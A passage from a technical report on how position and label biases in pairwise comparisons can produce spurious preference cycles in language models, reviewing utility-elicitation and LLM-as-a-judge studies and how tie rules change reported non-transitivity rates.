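An order-robust cycle therefore needs another explanation, and one possibility is chance. The proof applies to the model's true majorities, but a study measures only a sample of its answers. If a researcher asks about each pair once in each order, a model that answers at random, with even odds, has a one in four chance of picking a particular option both times. The chance that all three pairs form a cycle in a particular direction is 1/64, so the chance of a cycle in either direction is 1/32, or 3.1%. For A, B and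 C with a bias of 0.4, the chance is 2.7% (own calculation). A study of thousands of triples would therefore find many such cycles by chance.

Another explanation is a bias towards something other than position, such as a letter that stays with an option when the order changes. The last explanation is that the preferences really are inconsistent. An effect that depends on both the pair and the order can produce the same choices. Suppose coming first gives the promise an extra 0.4 when it is compared with the lie, but gives the lie nothing extra. The model then makes the same choices as one with a position bias of 0.2 in this pair and a value gap 0.2 wider in the promise's favour. If such shifts appear in several pairs and do not fit any set of values, choices in the two orders cannot distinguish them from inconsistent preferences.

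The order-robust rule discards information. In the example with a bias of 0.4, all three value gaps are smaller than the bias, so the winner of every pair changes with the order. The rule therefore finds no preferences, whereas averaging recovers the full ranking if the study has enough answers.

### What to do with ties

Some models always choose the first option when two are close in value. Across both orders, each option is then chosen exactly half the time, so the recorded result depends on the study's rule for ties.

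If the researcher breaks each tie with one coin toss, the results match those of showing each pair once in a random order, including the cycle rate of one in four when every pair is close. If the researcher instead breaks ties in favor of whichever option is higher on a fixed list, the results match those of the list design. If the researcher records ties as ties, there are no cycles.

Recorded ties can still look inconsistent. Suppose A, B and C have values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 and the bias is 0.5. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A beats C in both orders. These results are compatible because a tie here means only that the gap was too small to overcome the bias, so tied items can differ in value. The two gaps of 0.4 add up to 0.8, which is large enough to overcome it. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) treats such patterns as a form of non-transitivity, reports that inequalities of this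 type dominate its counts, and notes that they can be valid.

The table gives the expected share of triples under each rule for a model with consistent, evenly spread values and a position bias of either 0.2 or the full range of values. The calculation, done for this report, assumes enough answers to know which option wins in each order.

| Treatment of a pair with a different winner in each order | b = 0.2 | b = 1 |
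|---|---|---|
| Record a tie, count only cycles of wins | 0% | 0% |
| Toss a coin once and keep the result | 4.8% | 25% |
| Favour the option higher on a random list | 1.47% | 0% |
| Record a tie, count "tie, tie, win" as inconsistent | 8.8% | 0% |

The model is the same in every row, but at a bias of 0.2 the share of triples that appear inconsistent ranges from zero to nearly 9%. At full bias, there are no "tie, tie, win" patterns, but only because every pair is a tie.

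One pattern of ties suggests more than a constant bias. If A beats B and B beats C in both orders, both gaps in value exceed the bias, so the gap between A and C must exceed it too. If A and C still tie, either the bias is larger for that pair or the values do not explain the choices.

A researcher can also let the model answer "tie". *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices cannot show how often a model would have given that answer. For example, a model that picks A in 52.4% of forced choices might always have a slight preference between the two options, or it might call 90% of the comparisons ties if allowed and split the rest 52.4 to 47.6.

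Allowing ties does not remove the need to show both orders, because the chance of a tie also depends on the order. In Davidson and Beaver's 1977 model, as described in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), the order changes the strength of the first option but not the weight given to ties. Ties are therefore most likely when the first option is worse by exactly b, the size of the position bias, because the bias then makes up the difference (own calculation).

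### When the bias differs between pairs

If the position bias is the same in every pair, the averaged rates meet all three conditions for consistent choices. The averaged rate rises with the gap between the two options, so the pair with the widest gap has the highest rate, as strong stochastic transitivity requires. The triangle inequality follows from this (own calculation).

If the bias varies between pairs, the averages can fail the strong form. Suppose A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, and the model has a bias of 4 when A meets C but none in the other pairs. A then beats B, and B beats C, 73% of the time each, but A beats C only 56% of the time (own calculation), below the 73% the strong form requires. The weak form still holds, because averaging can shrink A's margin over C but never reverse it.

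The triangle inequality can fail too. If A, B and C have values of 6, 3 and 0, and there is a position bias of 10 between A and C only, then A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 95% of the time, and C beats A 49% of the time. These rates sum to 2.40, above the limit of 2 (own calculation). No mixture of rankings could produce them, even though the model has one fixed set of values. A researcher who relied on this test alone would wrongly conclude that the values were inconsistent.

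In both examples, the bias is strongest in the pair with the widest gap, and it has to be large. It is unclear how common this is in practice. Still, a failure of the strong form in a balanced study is weak evidence of inconsistent values unless the researcher checks whether the bias varies between pairs. Researchers can check this using the rates in each order, so a study should report those rates alongside the average.

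### Letters and other labels

Showing both orders removes the effect of labels only if each label keeps the same position when the options are swapped. Let l be the advantage an option gets from being labeled X instead of Y. If X always marks the first option, that option gets a total advantage of b + l, and showing both orders cancels both parts.

By contrast, a letter that stays with one option for the whole study can distort the ranking but cannot create a cycle. For example, if its letter raises the secret's value from 0 to 0.3, the secret moves ahead of the promise (0.2) and the lie (0.1).

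Collecting more answers or swapping positions would not reveal the mistake. Xu and colleagues prove this for any fixed feature of an option, because an increase in the option's value can be offset by a decrease in the feature's effect, leaving every choice probability unchanged. Their main example is wordiness. Across 48 sets of answers, collecting up to 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about how much of an answer's apparent quality came from its wordiness. Swapping the order and taking a vote did not improve the rankings either. Showing the same content in both a wordy and a terse version did work. For letters, the equivalent is to show the same option under both letters.

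Cycles can return if the researcher draws the letters at random for each pair and then keeps them. An option may then have X in one comparison and Y in the next. Suppose l is 0.4, b is 0.1, and A, B and C again have values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If A has the letter X against B, B has it against C, and C has it against A, the rates are as follows (own calculation):

| Choice | When shown first | When shown second |
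|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 60% |
| B over C | 65% | 60% |
| C over A | 57% | 52% |

This cycle is order-robust because every winner wins in both orders, even though the underlying values are consistent. Swapping the positions cancels the position bias b but not the letter bias l when each option keeps its letter within a pair. Such letters have the same effect as fixed orders drawn at random, so the rates for that design apply, with l in place of b.

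Swapping the letters as well solves the problem. If each option appears under both letters in both places, the four versions of a question have pulls of b + l, b − l, −b + l and −b − l. These form two pairs of opposites, so the average over all four is above one half exactly when the gap is positive (own calculation). A researcher who can run only two versions should choose an opposite pair, which the ordinary swap produces when the letters stay in their places.

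Checking directly whether position and label act independently requires all four versions. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) tested position and label separately.

The experiment in that paper used a version of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained to give the same answer after the ordinary swap. On JudgeBench, a set of paired comparisons, the model kept its choice 79% of the time when only the labels changed, but 45.5% when only the order did. On PreferenceBench, another set, the rates were 63% and 67%, against 87% after the ordinary swap. Good results on the ordinary swap can therefore hide a strong response to labels or position alone, at least in a model trained on that swap.

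### Reversing the question

A researcher can also keep the order and reverse the question, from "which is worse?" to "which is less bad?". If the model leans towards picking the first option under both wordings, that lean makes the option look worse under the original question and better under the reversed one.

Suppose the model sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, with the usual values and a bias of 0.4. When asked which option is worse, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. When asked which is less bad, it again picks the first option in each pair, in 57%, 57% and 65% of its answers. These answers imply that B is worse than A, C is worse than B, and A is worse than C (own calculation). The cycle produced by position bias has therefore reversed, while a cycle in the model's actual judgments of severity would keep its direction.

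Reversing the question works as a test only if the bias is the same under both wordings, and it may not be. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with comparative maths problems in which words such as "more" and "less" steered models' answers towards the word used, even when the questions were logically equivalent. If the bias is 0.4 under one wording and 0.1 under the other, pooling the two leaves half the difference, 0.15, as a position bias (own calculation), which is more than the gap of 0.1 between neighbouring options. Reversing the question is therefore a useful extra check, but a poor substitute for swapping the order.

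### Estimating the bias from the answers

If a study did not run both orders, a researcher may still be able to estimate b and remove its effect. The usual method is to add an order term to the Bradley–Terry model, as Davidson and Beaver did. Butler and Whelan give their formula in terms of strengths, π, and an advantage for the first option, γ:

chance that i beats j when i comes first = γπᵢ/(γπᵢ + πⱼ)

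This is the formula s(gap + b) in another form, with γ equal to e^b and each strength equal to e raised to the option's value. Fitting the model means finding strengths and a γ that reproduce each option's number of wins and the total number of wins for whichever option was shown first. Standard software can do this, including the package that estimated the home advantage in the baseball example.

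When both orders are available, the value gap is the average of the two win rates' log-odds, and the bias is half their difference. The log-odds of a rate p are log(p/(1 − p)), which is the inverse of the function s. If A beats B 62.2% of the time from first place and 42.6% from second, the log-odds are 0.5 and −0.3, so the value gap is 0.1 and the bias is 0.4 (own calculation). Averaging log-odds avoids the shrinkage that comes from averaging the rates.

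Many researchers average the rates from the two orders. *Who can we trust?* (2026) does so before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. Cai and colleagues prove that if there is any position bias, the averaged rates for three or more options almost never fit such a model exactly, although the error is small when the bias is small. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends fitting an order term instead of using average win rates. Liu and colleagues found that adjusting for position reduced prediction error on new data by 14% to 23% across four data sets.

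Zhang and colleagues show that one pair shown in a single order is not enough to separate the value gap from the position bias. Three pairs are enough if they form a loop, because the value gaps from A to B to C and back to A sum to zero, so anything left in the summed log-odds must come from the bias. In the ring from the start of the discussion of single-order designs, the log-odds were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which sum to 1.2. The winner came first all three times, so this sum is 3b, and b is 0.4. With the list C, B, A, the log-odds of C over B, B over A and A over C are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2. They sum to 0.4, which equals b, because C comes first in the last comparison, so the bias there counts against A and cancels the bias in one of the other two (own calculation).

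Cai and colleagues give the general rule that the bias can be estimated if, in at least one loop, the number of comparisons with the first-shown option ahead differs from the number with it behind. A loop of three always meets this condition because three is odd, so any study that compares every pair among three or more options allows an estimate. The ring is the worst arrangement for false cycles but the best for measuring the bias. The bias adds up to 3b in a ring and only b in a list, so the estimate from a list has roughly three times the standard error (own calculation).

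This method assumes that the model's values are consistent, which is what a study of cycles is meant to test, so it attributes the whole sum around the loop to position bias. With three options in a single order, there are three rates and three unknowns (two gaps and b), so the formula fits any result exactly. It would give a ranking and a large estimate of b even for a model with no position bias and truly cyclic preferences. Four options in a single order give six rates for four unknowns, which leaves two checks on the fit, and eight options leave 20. Showing three options in both orders gives six rates for three unknowns, which leaves three checks (own calculation).

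In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) use a shortcut for detecting position bias that needs no loops. If texts are assigned to the two positions at random, the first and second texts should be equally good on average, so an average preference rate above one half for the first text indicates a bias. The average was 0.78 for Llama2-7B and 0.51 for Mistral-7B, two small models from 2023. Correcting for the bias greatly improved Llama2-7B's rankings but made little difference to Mistral-7B's. In a test with Mistral-7B, corrected single-order comparisons did about as well as the same number of comparisons split between both orders.

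The shortcut tends to underestimate the bias when the options are far apart. If b is 1.5 and the first option is better by 2 half the time and worse by 2 the other half, the average rate is 67%, which converts to a bias of 0.73. The shortcut can fail completely if the order is not random. In the earlier list from worst to best, with values of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a bias of 0.6, the first option won 52%, 52% and 40% of the answers. The average of 48% converts to almost no bias, although the results form an artifact cycle. The sum around the loop gives the correct 0.6 (own calculation).

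Neither method works well when a model's answers barely vary, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite. With values of 2, 1 and 0 and a bias of 4, A beats B 99.3% of the time when A is shown first, so all 20 answers in that order would favour A in 87% of studies (own calculation). Data from other pairs may still give a finite estimate, and Butler and Whelan provide a procedure for identifying which probabilities would be estimated as 0 or 1. But if the first option wins every comparison in both orders, the estimated bias is infinite and every ranking fits the answers equally well.

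## Five hundred outcomes ranked by 23 models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a balanced design to study what language models value. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a cut in global poverty or an asteroid strike, and asked 18 open and five proprietary models which of two they preferred. The prompt labelled the first outcome A and the second B, and allowed only a letter in reply. Larger models produced fewer cycles than smaller ones, and a single utility scale predicted their choices better. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent value systems, which become more coherent as the models get larger.

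Each model answered every question ten times in each order, and the researchers pooled the 20 answers. They set the temperature to 1, so each model drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. At a temperature of 0, a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time.

The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them to estimate the utilities. They began with a random set in which each outcome appeared twice, then added pairs in batches, choosing outcomes that looked close in utility and had few comparisons so far. After each batch they refitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome x a mean utility μ and a spread σ:

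chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Like s, it rises from 0 to 1 and equals 50% at 0, so x is predicted to win more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher. The fitted utilities therefore cannot form a cycle, although unequal spreads can break strong stochastic transitivity (own calculation). The formula has no term for the order in which the options appear, because the pooling is meant to remove the effect of order.

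The researchers tested the fit by checking how often the utilities predicted the majority choice in randomly drawn pairs left out of the fitting. The utilities were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, and 50.3% of the time for a simulated model that answered A or B at random.

### Cycles in the fitted data

The researchers drew random sets of three outcomes, called triads, and found that fewer than 1% formed a cycle in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each choice. Both versions of the paper refer to Appendix C for the method, but that appendix covers robustness checks in the first version and limitations in the final one. The omission matters because triads taken from the 8,965 fitted pairs would contain many close outcomes, while triads from all 500 outcomes would contain few.

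The final version reports the logarithm of the cycle probability as −0.484 for the random model and −1.61 for GPT-4o. If the logarithms are base 10, the probabilities are 33% and 2.5%. Natural logarithms would give 62% and 20%, but 62% is far more than coin tosses can produce. So GPT-4o is probably not one of the models with a cycle probability below 1%.

Even 33% is higher than the expected 25%, and ties may be the reason. If twenty coin tosses decide each pair, 17.6% of pairs tie ten to ten. Coin tosses then give 14% if only cycles of three wins count, and 32% if the count also includes triads in which x beats y, y beats z, and x only ties with z (own calculation). The right baseline therefore depends on the tie rule, but GPT-4o's 2.5% is well below all of these figures.

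GPT-4o's cycle rate and the error rate of its fitted utilities together suggest that most of its reversals are between outcomes of similar value. The utilities got 8% of the held-out pairs wrong. If the model reversed a random 8% of pairs, 7.4% of triads would form cycles. If it instead had no stable winner in the closest 16% of pairs, and half of those went the wrong way, the error rate would also be 8%, but only 1.0% of triads would form cycles for evenly spread values (own calculation). The reported cycle rate of 2.5% is closer to the second case. The second case also shows that a model with a cycle rate of 1% could have no stable preference in about one pair in six.

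### The same letter in both orders

An appendix on order effects looks at pairs in which the models had low confidence, which Mazeika and colleagues define as giving less than 70% of all 20 answers to the more popular outcome. Across its low-confidence pairs, each model leaned towards one letter whichever outcome came first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, strongly favoured "B".

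However, the order effect also lowers confidence, so low confidence does not show that a model was close to indifferent. Suppose the value gap is 3 and the bias is 5. An unbiased model would choose the better outcome 95% of the time, but the biased model's rate, pooled over both orders, is only 56% (own calculation). The pair would count as low-confidence despite a strong underlying preference. Shi and colleagues' measure of quality has a similar problem.

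Mazeika and colleagues argue in the appendix that models express indifference by picking the same letter in both orders when the prompt forces a choice. One piece of evidence is GPT-4o's choice between a car and various sums of money. It chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders at $10,000, but at $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders. They infer that the model has meaningful preferences and was indifferent at $3,000.

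The example is consistent with either indifference or a position bias that overrides a modest preference. If the model prefers more money to less, at most one sum can be worth exactly as much as the car. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $2,500 and $4,000, exact indifference could explain at most one of the three results. The published example can't distinguish between the two explanations because it includes only one sum at which the order of the options determines the choice.

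It does put an upper limit on the size of the bias. Suppose that value rises with the logarithm of the sum, the form that Mazeika and colleagues fit to quantities of other goods. Order then decides the choice for sums within a certain factor of the car's worth, the same above as below. These sums all lie between $1,000 and $10,000, so that factor is at most the square root of ten. The effect of the letter or position is thus equivalent to no more than about a threefold change in the money (own calculation).

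Pooling the two orders also clearly improved predictions of held-out choices across a wide range of models. Mazeika and colleagues call this strong evidence for the indifference account, because pooling turns "always A" into an even split, which is how a utility model represents indifference.

But pooling would also improve the fit if the bias were overriding real preferences. Suppose the values are evenly spread and the bias is 20% of their range. The gap between the two outcomes is then smaller than the bias in 36% of pairs. If the researchers showed each pair in one random order, half of those pairs, or 18% of all pairs, would have the wrong winner (own calculation). Pooling removes the errors whether the gaps are zero or nonzero but smaller than the bias. The better fit shows that the order effect is not part of the model's ranking of outcomes, but it does not show what causes the effect.

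A more direct test would use the small differences that remain after pooling. If a model is exactly indifferent, its answers on the pairs that flip with the order should split evenly. If the bias is hiding a preference, the answers should slightly favour the outcome with the higher utility, as estimated from other pairs. That outcome's share could be as low as 52.4%, as in the earlier example with a bias of 0.4, which is too close to half to detect with 20 answers. Combining just over 80 such pairs would put the share two standard errors above one half (own calculation).

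The final version of the paper adds that order effects do not matter for fitting utilities, as long as the fit is good after averaging over order. This claim is weaker but better supported, since averaging restores the ranking whatever the size of the bias. Averaging does not help someone who asks the model only once when using it to make a decision.

As in the moral prompt described earlier, each label always appeared in the same position, so the experiment cannot show whether the models favour the label or the position. The researchers tried other labels, including "1" and "2", "Red" and "Blue", and "X" and "Y", and the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed. But pooling the two orders would have cancelled any effect of those labels too.

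### When order overrides a preference

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, set out to separate indifference from a preference that the order has overridden. They define three classes of pair, based on a model's answers at temperatures 0 and 1, with each order shown equally often:

- A preference is robust if the model chooses the same option in both orders at temperature 0 and also chooses it more than half the time at temperature 1.
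- A preference is fragile if the position decides the choice at temperature 0, but one option wins more than half of the pooled answers at temperature 1.
- The model is indifferent if the position decides at temperature 0 and the pooled answers at temperature 1 split evenly.

They illustrate a fragile preference with two options worth 5 and 5.1 and a bonus of 0.2 for coming first. At temperature 0, the model always picks the first option, even when it is the worse one. They represent a higher temperature by adding random noise of up to 0.4 either way. The model then picks the better option 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it picks the better option 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% at temperature 0, where the preference can't be detected.

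The experiments used three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The models chose between paint colours for a child's room and between résumés for four professions, at four levels of quality. Yin and colleagues deliberately picked options that were close in quality. At temperature 0, position decided the choice between two colours at least 98% of the time for every model and quality level. That figure is weak evidence of how common order effects are, because the researchers had chosen pairs in which neither colour consistently won.

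They then asked about each pair 600 times at temperature 1. One option won significantly more than half of the answers in eight of the 12 colour pairs and five of the 12 résumé pairs. Of those eight colour pairs, three had a winner with 61% to 65% of the answers. The other five had a winner with 54% to 56%, which is weaker evidence given the number of tests. The remaining pairs may reflect indifference or a preference too small to detect.

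One of the clearest cases is Claude 3 Haiku's choice between Pale Linen and Oyster. Pale Linen won 64% of the 600 answers, and in an initial set of 100 the model picked the second colour 80% of the time. These figures imply that Pale Linen won about 94% of the time when it came second but only 34% when it came first. The value gap is about 1.0 and the bias towards the second position about 1.7, so an unbiased model would choose Pale Linen 74% of the time (own calculation). The model was therefore probably not indifferent, even though it usually chose the colour it valued less when Pale Linen came first.

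The results from Yin and colleagues also suggest that a fixed letter used to signal indifference is not the whole explanation. Their prompts asked for the name of a colour or a candidate, so the models had no letter to choose, yet the position effects were strong. The preferred position also changed with quality. Models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model, did the same at temperature 1, choosing the first colour 91% of the time at the highest quality level and 2% at the lowest. If models were using position to express indifference, there would be no obvious reason for the preferred position to change with quality.

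These results show that an order effect is not in itself evidence of equal value, and that some models choose an option they value less because of where it appears. Yin and colleagues did not test GPT-4o, so it may still be true that GPT-4o sometimes answers "A" because it values two outcomes equally.

Yin and colleagues also warn that averaging both orders at temperature 0 can hide a fragile preference, because each option then wins exactly half the time. They recommend asking many times at a higher temperature. For a one-word answer, temperature divides the log-odds, so raising it shrinks the value gap and the bias by the same factor, and the same pairs can still reverse when the order changes. A higher temperature can still make a preference easier to see. With a gap of 1 and a bias of 4, the better option wins 50% of the time across both orders at temperature 0, 52% at 1 and 55% at 2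 (own calculation).

### How large the bias is, and how many cycles it could produce

How this dispute is resolved determines which options artifact cycles can affect. If order decided only between options of exactly equal value, an artifact cycle would need three such options, and no real preference would be lost. If order can override a preference, the cycles can also occur among any three options where both adjacent gaps in value are smaller than the bias.

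With the gap and bias estimated for Claude 3 Haiku, even some clear preferences can appear to form cycles. Suppose three colours are ranked with a gap of 1.0 between neighbours, and the bias is 1.7. An unbiased model would choose the best over the worst 88% of the time. But if a researcher showed each pair in only one order, chosen at random, the majority choices would form a cycle one time in four (own calculation).

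Other biases in the colour experiment were larger. GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two high-quality colours 98% of the time at temperature 1, which implies a bias of about 3.9 if it valued them equally (own calculation). Xu and colleagues' estimates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 were smaller than the 1.7 for Claude 3 Haiku. Because the bias changes direction with quality, using one b per model can also be badly wrong for a list that mixes good and bad outcomes. However, the options in a close triple will often be similar in quality, so the bias will often have the same direction for all three.

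The number of cycles depends on how large the bias is relative to the full range of values, which the colour experiment cannot measure. *Utility Engineering* reports an average confidence of 90.3% for GPT-4o, which allows a rough estimate. If the model always gave the same answer to a question in a given order, its confidence would be 100% for pairs where order made no difference and 50% for pairs where order decided the answer. An average of 90.3% would then mean that order decided about 19% of the pairs. If the values were evenly spread, the bias would be about 10% of their range. Showing each pair in only one random order would then have produced cycles in about 1.4% of triads (own calculation). The estimate may be too high because the study favoured close pairs, or too low because some order effects are only partial.

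Showing both orders should have removed these cycles, unless the analysis broke ties at random. If it did, the 1.4% would return and could account for about half of the 2.5% reported for GPT-4o. The rest could come from chance variation in 20 answers or from real inconsistency.

### Seven newer models

Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure in June 2026 with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*). They replaced the 500 varied outcomes with four narrower sets of 136 to 168 outcomes each. Three sets covered numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, country or animal species, and the fourth covered political policies. They showed each pair in both orders and fitted separate utilities for each model and set.

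The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and between 88.9% and 100% in individual cases. Zhou and Ackerman also report that the choices passed checks for transitivity. By the same reasoning as for GPT-4o, an error rate of 5.6% would produce cycles in about 0.5% of triads if all the errors were between close options, or 5.3% if they were spread at random (own calculation).

Accuracy was high partly because the comparisons were easier. Saving 1,000 people is clearly better than saving one, and the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved. Accuracy was lowest for policies (92.1%), which have no number to compare. The replication also used temperature 0, so any preference that flipped with the order of the options would have appeared as a tie. It is therefore good evidence that newer models consistently rank outcomes they value very differently, but weaker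 evidence about outcomes they value almost equally.

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the rankings affected anything else the models did. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that the best text would lead a sponsor to fund a particular outcome. Other language models judged the texts without seeing the offer. The judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so they could write better texts but did not do so for the outcomes they ranked highly.

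## Judging chatbot answers and student texts: how tie rules change the count

In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, language models read two texts and picked the better one. Researchers now use such judges to rank chatbots and grade essays, and several have checked whether the judges' preferences form cycles. Those who show each pair in both orders need a tie rule for pairs where the order changes the result. Some of the studies that Pokharel and colleagues list count strict cycles, with three wins and no ties, while others use broader measures of inconsistency. The tie rule and the measure can affect the count more than the choice of judge does. In one study, dropping the tie rule cuts the share of inconsistent cases from 21% to 2%.

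### Three chatbots at a time

That study concerns AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline chatbot. If the judge's preferences form cycles, the ranking depends on the choice of baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of answers from 20 chatbots to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

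Both judges are now outdated, so the rates below are weak evidence about current judges. The effect of the tie rule, however, is arithmetic and applies to any judge. An evaluation by Norman (2026) covers 21 judges from nine providers, including the leading models of April 2026.

For each instruction, the researchers gave the judge model two answers, labelled "m" and "M", and asked which was better. They read the probability of each label directly from the model, twice in each order, and averaged the four results. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

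They then chose four sets of three chatbots, with either a large or a small difference in AlpacaEval win rate between neighbours. The table gives the share of instructions on which each judge's preferences were "non-transitive", with and without the tie band. The win rates are in brackets.

| Three chatbots, best first | GPT-4-Turbo, with band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
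|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large: GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, small: GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, large: Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Small, small: Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

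The judges' answers are the same with and without the tie band, so the whole difference comes from the counting rule. With the band, each pair has three possible results, which gives 27 patterns for three pairs. Thirteen of these fit a ranking that allows ties. The other 14 count as non-transitive, but only two of them are strict cycles. In six more, A beats B and B beats C, but A ties with C. In the remaining six, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C (own calculation). Without the band, exact ties almost never occur, so only the two strict cycles remain. The rates that Gupta and Kumar found for summaries, 0.8% to 4.1%, also cover only strict cycles, so they are comparable with the columns without a band.

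The paper's list of the 14 patterns seems to contain two misprints. In both entries, B beats A and C, which fits a ranking. Changing B's win over C to a tie gives the two missing patterns. The misprints probably did not affect the counts, because one of them is the ordinary ranking B, A, C, which would turn up far more often among three similar chatbots than the 2.86% in the table.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's 21% to 23% is close to the 25% that coin tosses produce only by coincidence, because the 25% baseline applies to strict cycles when there are no ties. Under the broader definition, a judge that answers at random and ties on a third of the pairs would be non-transitive 52% of the time. A random judge's rate stays above 25% until ties make up 90% of the pairs (own calculation).

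A judge with perfectly consistent values could also reach GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate. If those values are evenly spread and the judge declares a tie whenever two of them differ by less than a fixed threshold, the pattern "tie, tie, win" appears in 22% of triples when either 64% or 84% of pairs tie (own calculation).

GPT-3.5-Turbo ties so often because its choices depend mostly on the order of the answers and average to about one half over both orders. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order changed the winner of at least one of the three pairs.

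A tie band hides larger differences in quality when the judge is biased. For an unbiased judge, the band from 0.475 to 0.525 covers value gaps of up to 0.1. With a bias of 4, it covers gaps of up to 1.17. An unbiased judge would pick the better answer 76% of the time at a gap of 1.17. With the biased judge, three answers with values of 1.6, 0.8 and 0 would produce "tie, tie, win" and count as non-transitive (own calculation).

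### Which conclusions depend on the band

Xu, Ruis and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is more non-transitive. This holds in all four sets with the band, but without it GPT-4-Turbo has more cycles in two of them, including the closest set, where it has 23 out of 805 and GPT-3.5-Turbo has 16 (own calculation).

The researchers introduced the band partly because GPT-3.5-Turbo's low cycle rate seemed to overstate its consistency. They suggest that once averaging has removed the position bias, the judge's other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determine the winner. This is plausible, since a fixed bonus cannot create cycles.

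A second measure in the paper, which does not use the band, predicts each rate from the other two with the Bradley–Terry model and records the mismatch, with 0 for a perfect fit. GPT-3.5-Turbo scores about 0.26, and GPT-4-Turbo 0.11 to 0.14. But the published formula measures the mismatch before averaging over the two orders, so position bias raises the score. A judge that values three answers equally but has a bias of 4 would score 0.12 if every pair were shown in the order of a single list, or every pair in the reverse order (own calculation, natural logarithms). The high score for GPT-3.5-Turbo may therefore reflect its position bias more than any inconsistency in its values.

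The band also affects the paper's advice on position bias. The researchers compared averaging over both orders with showing each pair once, in a random order. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it increased non-transitivity slightly, so they warn that showing both orders may make the problem worse with weak judges.

However, a single random order produces strict cycles, while averaging produces ties, many of which count as violations under the broader definition. Without the band, averaging leaves GPT-3.5-Turbo with cycles on at most 2% of instructions, so the warning does not hold for strict cycles.

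GPT-4-Turbo's few cycles disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the instructions. With both orders shown, none of the 1,140 sets of three chatbots formed a cycle in overall win rates. When the researchers instead used one randomly chosen answer per pair and instruction, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus, whose AlpacaEval win rates are within about three points of each other.

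### Cycles that survive the swap

For the closest set of chatbots, Xu, Ruis and colleagues also split the 805 instructions by whether the order of the answers changed GPT-4-Turbo's choice. On 217 of them, it picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Without the tie band, one of these was non-transitive, compared with 22 of the other 588. The researchers conclude that position bias contributes to non-transitivity but is not its only cause. They suggest that when answers are similar, the judge's criteria may change from pair to pair, as in rock-paper-scissors.

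The reasoning is sound, because position bias alone cannot produce a cycle that remains when the order of the answers is swapped, but a single case is weak evidence. If GPT-4-Turbo had answered at random on only 4% of the instructions, answering once in each order, chance would have produced about one such cycle (own calculation). The judge ran at temperature 0, which makes random answers less likely but does not rule them out. The researchers still found enough variation between calls that they repeated each one.

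The other 22 cases are also hard to explain by position bias alone, because the cycles appear in the averages over both orders. Position bias may still have contributed by shrinking the margins.

Close answers are the most sensitive to presentation order, but they are also the most likely to produce cycles with any noisy judge, so the higher rate among the 588 does not show how much position bias contributed.

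The researchers tried five other prompts on the same three chatbots. The table gives the results without the tie band.

| Prompt for GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions with the same winners in both orders | Non-transitive among these | Non-transitive among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 217 | 1 | 22 |
| Direct answer, with a checklist | 227 | 0 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 1 | 46 |
| Reasoning first, with a checklist | 268 | 5 | 47 |
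| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 210 | 5 | 87 |
| Reasoning first, with a checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 10 | 129 |

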